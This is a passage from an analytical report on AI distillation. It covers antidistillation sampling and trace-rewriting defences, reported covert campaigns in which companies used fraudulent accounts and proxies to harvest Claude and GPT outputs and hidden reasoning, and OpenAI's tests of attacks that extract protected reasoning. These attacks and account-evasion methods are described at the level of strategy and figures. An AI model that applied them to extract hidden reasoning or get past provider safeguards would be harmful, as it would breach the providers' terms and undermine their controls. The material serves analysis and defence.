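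OpenAI's student also had poorer training material than a determined copier would have. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trained it on the summaries, not on traces reconstructed from them. Zhang and colleagues found that this choice made an enormous difference with GPT-5.4 mini. Reconstructing the traces first might have closed part of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from this in programming.

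The amount of later training may matter too. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap between its student models. But a longer run would be expensive because long security tasks take a long time to check, as do the software engineering tasks that DeepSeek used sparingly for R1. Good traces are more useful to a developer copying a model when reinforcement learning is slow and expensive.

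The effect of the student model's size is harder to judge because neither experiment varied size alone. A 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to use whatever a full trace adds. If so, full traces would have a greater advantage in the larger models that matter commercially.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that traces need protection, and outsiders cannot repeat its experiment without access to its traces. It used one starting model and one training procedure, and says it is testing others. Still, its result is more relevant to current competition, because leading developers now compete largely on long programming tasks. The maths experiments are better evidence about the short problems that the first reasoning models became known for solving.

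### Traces that teach badly

Some researchers have looked for a way to show users a readable trace that is of little use for training. If this worked, a provider could restore some of the openness that customers lost in 2025.

Yash Savani and colleagues proposed one such defence in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A model normally picks each token according to how probable it is. Antidistillation sampling also estimates how much harm each candidate token would do to a student that trained on it. In simplified form, the score of a candidate v is

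log p(v) + λΔ(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token, Δ(v) is the estimated increase in a student's error on some later task, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Because the provider cannot know which student a copier will use, it calculates Δ with a stand-in model. Larger values of λ harm the student more but also push the teacher towards worse tokens. On two sets of maths problems, Savani and colleagues found that students of the altered traces did much worse than students of ordinary ones from an equally accurate teacher.

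Javaheri and colleagues checked whether this lasted through reinforcement learning. They used two students and expressed the strength of the defence as the share of accuracy the teacher lost. The scores are averages over three maths tests.

| Traces the student copied | Qwen 0.5B, before | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
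| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the half-billion-parameter Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the effect of the two milder settings. Javaheri and colleagues take this as a sign that tests that stop after fine-tuning can overstate a defence's strength. The result counts less against the defence, however, because copying had barely helped this student. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on unaltered traces averaged only 0.3 points more than the one that had copied nothing, though the difference was larger on Minerva.

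Copying did help the Llama student, and the defence still worked after reinforcement learning. The students trained on altered traces scored five to seven points lower than the student trained on unaltered ones, and also lower than the student that had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students trained on altered traces may simply have had a worse teacher.

In either case, the protection would make the product worse for customers. The defence began to work only at settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth. Weaker settings did not noticeably harm the Llama student, even before reinforcement learning. Few companies would accept such a loss of accuracy in a product they sell.

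Other defences rewrite the trace after the model has finished thinking, so the model can still reason normally. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) explore several ways to do this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. One instructs a language model to rewrite the trace so that it is harder to learn from. Another uses calculations about a student model's training to decide which tokens to change.

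PART, a rewriting method from 2025, removes self-talk from reasoning traces and reorders their intermediate conclusions. A person can still follow the argument, but the traces show a student model less of how to work from one step to the next. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the rewritten traces instead of the originals lowered its AIME 2024 score by about an eighth, from 54.17% to 46.88%. That was still slightly higher than the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. A defence of this strength would have made copying less efficient, but it would not have prevented others from reaching the level of the first public reasoning model.

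Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study of distillation attacks that trained the student models with reinforcement learning before evaluating a defence. Figures such as PART's may therefore shrink with further training, although the Llama result shows that they don't always disappear. Copiers could also paraphrase the traces, which often destroys subtle patterns in text. As Zhang and colleagues point out, reconstruction doesn't use the displayed trace, so a copier can discard an altered trace and work from the answer.

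### What customers need and copiers want

Javaheri and colleagues use the example of a mathematical proof to make the more general argument behind these results. A researcher may ask a model for a proof to check or extend, and a copier may ask for the same proof to train on. Leaving out steps would make the copier's work harder, but it would also make the proof less useful to the researcher. Since customers can switch to a competitor, no provider can make its answers much worse to prevent copying.

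The argument is strongest when the customer is paying for an explanation and weaker when the customer wants only a result. A company that asks a model to repair a program needs the repaired code and may have no use for the failed attempts. Someone trying to copy the model would value those attempts because they show how it recovers from mistakes. A provider can therefore hide much of the material useful for training a copy and still deliver what most customers asked for. OpenAI's experiment used this kind of work, and full traces had a clear advantage.

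Some customers do want to see the failures, though. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the trace is often the earliest sign that an automated process has gone wrong. Someone who can read it might stop an agent before it does something destructive. Customers need this more as models work for longer without supervision, so they have good reason to want traces for the same tasks where hiding them gives the most protection.

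A provider can avoid the trade-off by refusing an entire subject. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block cybersecurity questions, which Javaheri and colleagues consider sensible for a single dangerous field. Legitimate security researchers lose access too, along with those trying to copy the model. Refusing questions about mathematics or ordinary programming would remove much of what customers pay for.

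Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more optimistic, telling reporters in July 2026 that technology offered a way to solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Javaheri and colleagues also see some hope in systems that look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A single request for a proof looks the same whoever sends it, but thousands of related requests may not.

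Answers can also help train another model without being imitated. A closed model can write practice problems, supply reference answers for reinforcement learning or grade another model's attempts, all without revealing a trace. OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect the day it published its experiment, forbid customers from using its models to write training tasks, score or rank attempts, or select data, if the aim is to build a competing model.

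## Covert campaigns to collect outputs and hidden reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and three American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of adversarial distillation, which is distillation that violates a provider's terms, usually through disguised accounts. In 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese companies, and OpenAI reported a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. The reported volumes are far larger than the datasets used to train the first open reasoning models, but the disclosures don't show how much the collected outputs improved the accused companies' models.

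### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI gave no figures when it accused DeepSeek over R1 in January 2025. Companies began to publish them a year later. Google reported that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

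Anthropic's figures were much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies used proxy services, which resell access and open new accounts as fast as Anthropic bans old ones. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the collectors' requests with those of unrelated customers.

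MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the company most people had in mind, accounted for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic said all three wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and, in a later phase, Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning.

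Anthropic had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. These specifics give the claims more weight than a bare accusation, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports American limits on selling them chips. In the same post, it argued that Chinese progress doesn't show those limits have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

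### Alibaba and the larger counts of mid-2026

Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters saw. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), the letter alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

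The White House made its own accusation in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released the week before.

The largest figures come from Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two Alibaba figures cannot be added together. The later figure may be higher because Alibaba collected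 faster after the letter, or because Anthropic linked more of the earlier traffic to the company.

Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. That was about 80 times DeepSeek's whole February count of 150,000, so people who cite the February count to show that DeepSeek hardly used Claude are relying on an outdated figure.

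By September, hidden reasoning was a main target. Anthropic said Alibaba had collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to help train three generations of Qwen models. It said Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had also built systems to collect Claude's traces. Anthropic found no attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. When Reuters covered the report, Alibaba again did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

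### The American agencies' advisory

Two days before news organisations covered Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have taken billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The models they allegedly queried include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

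The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is a stronger claim than saying that the companies collected a lot of text, and supporting it would require showing how well the same models would have performed without the American outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector.

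The advisory adds official backing to the companies' accusations, but it may not be fully independent of them. Anthropic has said it shares technical evidence of these campaigns with the authorities.

### OpenAI's account of a campaign against hidden reasoning

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign much smaller than those Anthropic had reported, but aimed directly at the reasoning traces OpenAI had been hiding since o1. OpenAI said the operators had tried to extract these traces, which it called "protected reasoning", but had not broken its encryption or accessed its stored conversations.

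Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened the sign-up process and fixed the flaw.

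OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". The attribution is therefore weaker than Anthropic's from February, but the two companies separately named Moonshot for similar activity in the same month.

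OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Outsiders have in fact recovered hidden traces from several providers' models.

The 16,000 prompts were far fewer than Anthropic's millions, but if most had each yielded a trace, the operators would have collected in two days about as many traces as the 17,000 NovaSky used to train Sky-T1. A campaign for traces can be useful at a scale that would barely matter in a campaign for ordinary answers.

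### Extraction rates in OpenAI's tests

On 20 November, OpenAI reported progress against extraction. The company attacked its own models and measured how often it could recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) also reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI used six attacking models in the tests and credits the improvement to several layers of protection, including extra training and filters.

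The second result matters more for judging GPT-6.2 Astra, because an attacker would choose whichever method works more often. At a 54% success rate, collecting 1,000 traces takes about 1,850 attempts. At 0.9%, it takes about 111,000, roughly 60 times as many, which would stop a small group. But a collector that could send 3 million requests a day, as Alibaba allegedly did to Claude, would still get about 27,000 traces a day at 0.9% if nobody interrupted it.

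Somebody would probably interrupt a campaign that made millions of failed attempts, since they are conspicuous. According to DoNews, OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. The low success rate and the bans each force the collector to use more accounts. Stricter checks on new accounts would also help, but they inconvenience honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to weigh preventing misuse in general against keeping their products easy to use.

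The tests also cover only attacks that OpenAI knew how to make. Anthropic reports that collectors developed new techniques as its defences improved. One laboratory made more than 12,000 test requests to find out what would work, then used the few successful approaches in a larger campaign. The 0.2% figure is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but weaker evidence about how well its defences would resist new techniques.

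### The Chinese response and Reuters' review

The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations in general terms, saying Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official who knew of the exchange. It said it was open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters disclosed the talks on 17 November in an investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

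For the same investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies were developing software to automate it, and specialists were preparing the training material. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contained no instructions for companies to distil American models.

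As early as November 2024, before OpenAI had released the full o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in one of the papers how they selected about 5,000 answers from o1. They translated these with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

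In other papers, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters.

The documents are better evidence than the American accusations in that the people who did the distilling wrote them. But they describe a different activity. The researchers published openly, and AsiaOne's examples involve small quantities of answers and plans, with no sign of hidden traces or networks of fake accounts. The documents show that distilling American models was normal in China, but not that any particular company ran the campaigns Anthropic described.

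### What the exchanges amount to as training data

Anthropic counts exchanges, which are hard to compare with a training dataset. To make a rough comparison, the table assumes two different amounts of usable text per exchange.

The low assumption is 1,000 tokens, which is about the length of a summary and a short answer and fits the agencies' description of billions of tokens over millions of interactions. The high assumption is 5,000 tokens, closer to a full trace. R1's traces averaged about 6,000 tokens on one set of maths problems, and its dataset also included shorter examples of other kinds. At 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its six smaller models would total about 4 billion tokens.

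| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens, low | Tokens, high | Exchanges ÷ 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.75 billion | 0.2 |
| Moonshot, reported February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 17 billion | 4 |
| MiniMax, reported February | 13 million | 13 billion | 65 billion | 16 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 144 billion | 36 |
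| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 755 billion | 189 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 115 billion | 29 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 61 billion | 15 |

Every campaign except DeepSeek's first was several times larger than the dataset used to train open models on a par with o1-mini. But even the largest, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would equal only 1% to 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base.

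These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates of what the companies trained on. Developers discard much of what they collect. A coding agent may also send dozens of requests to finish one task, each repeating much of the earlier text. If a task took 50 requests, Alibaba's total would represent about 3 million tasks, still almost four times 800,000.

Some of the exchanges served purposes other than distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, which would speed up its research even without distillation. The accounts are hard to assign to one company because some that Anthropic attributes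 to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Even a small number of exchanges can be enough for fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to train s1, so 150,000 well-chosen ones would be plenty. But DeepSeek could already produce as many traces as it liked with its own models, so Claude's outputs were useful to it only where Claude could do something those models could not, such as finish a long programming task. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how often that was the case.

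### How much the campaigns helped

Nathan Lambert considers distillation standard practice and thinks people overstate its effect on Chinese models. His first claim is hard to dispute, since even CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank worried about adversarial distillation, notes that developers routinely distil their own models and that OpenAI has offered customers distillation tools.

Distillation also happens in both directions between American and Chinese companies. When the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched its Inkling model in July 2026, it said that it had begun the later training with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Critics quoted by Asia Times consider this the same practice that Washington has threatened to punish. The comparison undercuts the idea that distillation is inherently theft, but it is a weaker defence of the alleged campaigns, because Kimi K2.5 is open-weight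 and Thinking Machines needed no fake accounts to use it.

Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman take an alarmed view in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, written the month after the February disclosures. They argued that three American companies had published evidence of systematic, industrial-scale extraction. They stressed that the collectors wanted the most valuable abilities and that, according to OpenAI, some were trying to recreate the entire process of training a model. If that is right, the campaigns give the collectors much more than examples to imitate.

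The two sides disagree mainly about what the Chinese companies could have done without the American outputs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who calls the practice theft, describes it in Just Security as "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

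Lambert's scepticism is better supported for the early reasoning models than for those of 2026. R1-Zero and the open reproductions show that reinforcement learning could produce the central ability without a closed model's traces. No comparable experiment exists for long programming tasks, where training is slower and the American lead was larger. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding and agentic work using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That is evidence of what distillation can do, but it doesn't establish what Alibaba or Moonshot gained, since both also have strong research teams and their own training methods.

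### What the effort to extract traces implies

Companies that had Claude's answers still went to some trouble to get its hidden reasoning, even though they could have used traces from open-weight models, which are free and carry no risk of a ban. The behaviour Anthropic and OpenAI describe suggests that the collectors expected hidden traces to be more useful than answers, summaries or open traces. OpenAI's own experiment supports that expectation, because full traces had an advantage over summaries in long programming and security work.

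Attempts to collect hidden traces are only limited evidence that the traces are valuable. A company that already runs thousands of accounts can try to collect them at little extra cost, so it might do so for a small expected gain. Developers may also be wrong about what helps, as DeepSeek was when it spent time on tree search. Anthropic lists coding, tool use and the coordination of agents as targets of MiniMax's campaign, the largest in the February disclosure, but does not mention hidden traces. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently placed a high value on ordinary outputs from the newest model.

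The same evidence also weakens the case for hiding traces, because a successful extraction shows that the provider failed to protect a trace worth protecting. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, some of the best-funded competitors were reading Claude's reasoning in mid-2026, when ordinary customers and academic researchers could not read it. Hiding traces will mainly keep them from people unwilling to break the rules until providers can hold the success rate of extraction attempts near the level OpenAI reported in November.

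## How much delay the hiding can account for

Since early 2025, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months on most measures. Hidden traces can explain only part of that lag, because followers also have fewer chips and must train new models of their own. The speed with which people copied visible traces suggests that hiding them delayed the first open rivals to o1 by about three months at most, and more likely by between a few days and two months. The delay could be greater for the long programming and security tasks of 2026, but the published evidence doesn't support a firm estimate.

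### Lag in months and in points

On a chart of capability over time, the best closed models form one rising line and the best open-weight models form another below it. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the capability gap in points.

Epoch AI calculated both gaps on the ECI in October 2025. At each level that both lines had reached, it measured how much later the open models got there, then averaged the delays. For the vertical gap, it averaged the difference in scores over time. ECI scores carry some statistical error, so Epoch treated an open model as having caught up once the remaining difference was no longer significant. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. On average, open models were 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) or 7 points (0 to 14) behind.

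In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise using a different method. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points (7 to 11).

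This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. People often want to know instead when open models will be as good as today's closed ones, which requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) worked out both for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure. For the second, the trend in Chinese models' scores implied that they would take 11 months to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate.

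### Why four months and 8 points disagree

Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that speed, a gap of 8 points corresponds to

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months,

which is far more than four. Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, which lets an open model count as level with a closed one that scores a few points higher. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

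Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch's study, with a score of 151.6. The table shows how its lag depends on how large a shortfall still counts as a tie.

| Shortfall that counts as a tie | First closed model out of reach | Release date | Lag on 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 18 Nov 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Up to 2 points | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 11 Dec 2025 | 5.5 months |
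| Up to 3 points | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) | 5 Feb 2026 | 3.7 months |

The remaining difference, between six months and seven, is within the margin of error. It could also arise because the frontier jumps when companies release models, rather than rising by a steady 14 points a year. Six to seven months better describes the gap between scores in early 2026. Four months is the estimate if doubts are resolved in favor of open models.

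The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. According to the same Epoch analysis, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models, so 8 points would have taken 16 months to cover. If the leaders speed up and the followers keep pace, the lag in months shrinks even though the followers are no closer in ability. A shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that secrets have become harder to keep.

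### From GPT-4 to late 2026

In 2024, Epoch found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported Epoch's finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But closed models had improved slowly over that period. By the ECI, Llama was about level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini alongside o1-preview that September.

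More recent estimates include several for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months by October, and the same source gives about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

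*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research company SemiAnalysis, measures open models' lag separately for each era. It uses benchmarks typical of each era, sets the best score on each to 100 and averages the results. R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, and its May 2025 update closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the era of models that work as agents, which the study dates from Claude Opus 4.5, open models took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2.

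| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, on Epoch's study | 2024 | GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Coding and agent tasks | 4.8–6 months |
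| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

AISI's range covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

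If hidden traces mattered, the lag should be longer on longer work, since OpenAI found that full traces gave its student model an advantage in long security tasks. But reinforcement learning on such tasks is also slow and expensive, which favours the companies with the most chips. That could also explain the longer lag, and the test results can't separate the two explanations.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

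Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking, scaling01 found it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, about a third of its lag on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers have done well on, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 looked stronger still on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself selected, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch keeps mostly private, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

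Estimates of the past lag also depend on the choice of index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the Artificial Analysis index and puts the widest lag at almost ten months, around the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the lag in mid-2026 at 3.4 months.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. The comparison of 17 public and private benchmarks mentioned earlier put open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, by training it on similar problems. On one private set of unusual machine-learning problems, R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not fully match it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

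Private tests also have a bias, because evaluators often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and setup faults there can lower the models' scores. Even so, the true lag in 2026 seems more likely to be six months or more than three or four months.

### The gap before and after traces disappeared

The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

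The gap in points has moved up and down. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates from one of Epoch's charts that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5.

Chinese developers closed most of the original gap before leading American companies had shown them many raw reasoning traces. The gap then widened during 2025, when Google and Anthropic replaced their traces with summaries, but the timing does not fit well with hiding as the cause. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 to compare the best closed model with the best open-weight model on selected dates.

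| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Sep 2024, the day before o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.0 | 1 |
| 19 Jan 2025, the day before R1 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 10 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | o1, 142.7 | R1, 139.7 | 3 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3, 147.1 | R1, 139.7 | 7 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5 |
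| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 11 |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 |

The gap had already reached 7 points in April 2025, a month before Google and Anthropic withdrew their traces, and it was no wider that November. It reached 11 points in April 2026, which might be a delayed effect of the withdrawal. Kimi K3 then halved it, while providers were hiding more than ever. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, that narrowing is better evidence about leaks than about how useful hidden reasoning is.

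A single release can move the gap by several points in a day, as R1 did, so it is hard to infer the effect of any policy from these swings. The comparison also ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the gap may have widened again since then.

### What would have happened with visible traces

To isolate the effect of hiding, one has to compare the lag that occurred with the lag that would have occurred if OpenAI had shown o1's traces:

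delay from hiding = lag with traces hidden − lag with traces visible

Only the first lag is observable. The best evidence about the second is how long people took to copy reasoning models that did show their traces. NovaSky published Sky-T1 about six weeks after Alibaba released QwQ. R1 followed o1-preview by 130 days, so a simple estimate is

130 − 42 = 88 days,

or just under three months. This is an upper bound in one respect, because it attributes everything beyond those six weeks to hiding.

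It also compares two different achievements. R1 matched the full o1 on several tests, whereas Sky-T1 only came close to o1-preview's score on a mathematics exam. A fairer comparison would use the same performance level for both and start from the date when customers could first have collected the traces. For the full o1, that date is 5 December 2024. OpenAI published its scores in September, but outsiders couldn't have copied the model's traces before they could use it.

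| Level reached | Traces available from, if shown | First open-weight match | Lag | Lag minus six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's AIME 2024 score | 12 Sep 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 76 days | 34 days |
| o1's AIME 2024 score | 5 Dec 2024 | R1 | 46 days | 4 days |
| o1's ECI score, approximately | 5 Dec 2024 | R1's May 2025 update | 174 days | 132 days |

On mathematics, hiding the traces delayed open models by about a month in matching o1-preview and by less than a week in matching o1. The last row gives a delay of 132 days, but it is the least reliable because six weeks of copying did not produce a broadly capable model. Sky-T1 remained far behind o1-preview on science questions. Even with visible traces, a developer would have needed much longer than six weeks to match o1 across all the tests in the ECI, so the real delay would have been shorter than 132 days.

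### Where the estimate could be wrong

Copying might have taken less than six weeks. NovaSky was a university team with a small budget, and Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's within a week of releasing s1. A company that had prepared to collect o1's traces might have needed only two weeks. The delays on mathematics would then be 62 days for o1-preview and 32 for o1. Even if copying were instant, they could not exceed the full lags of 76 and 46 days.

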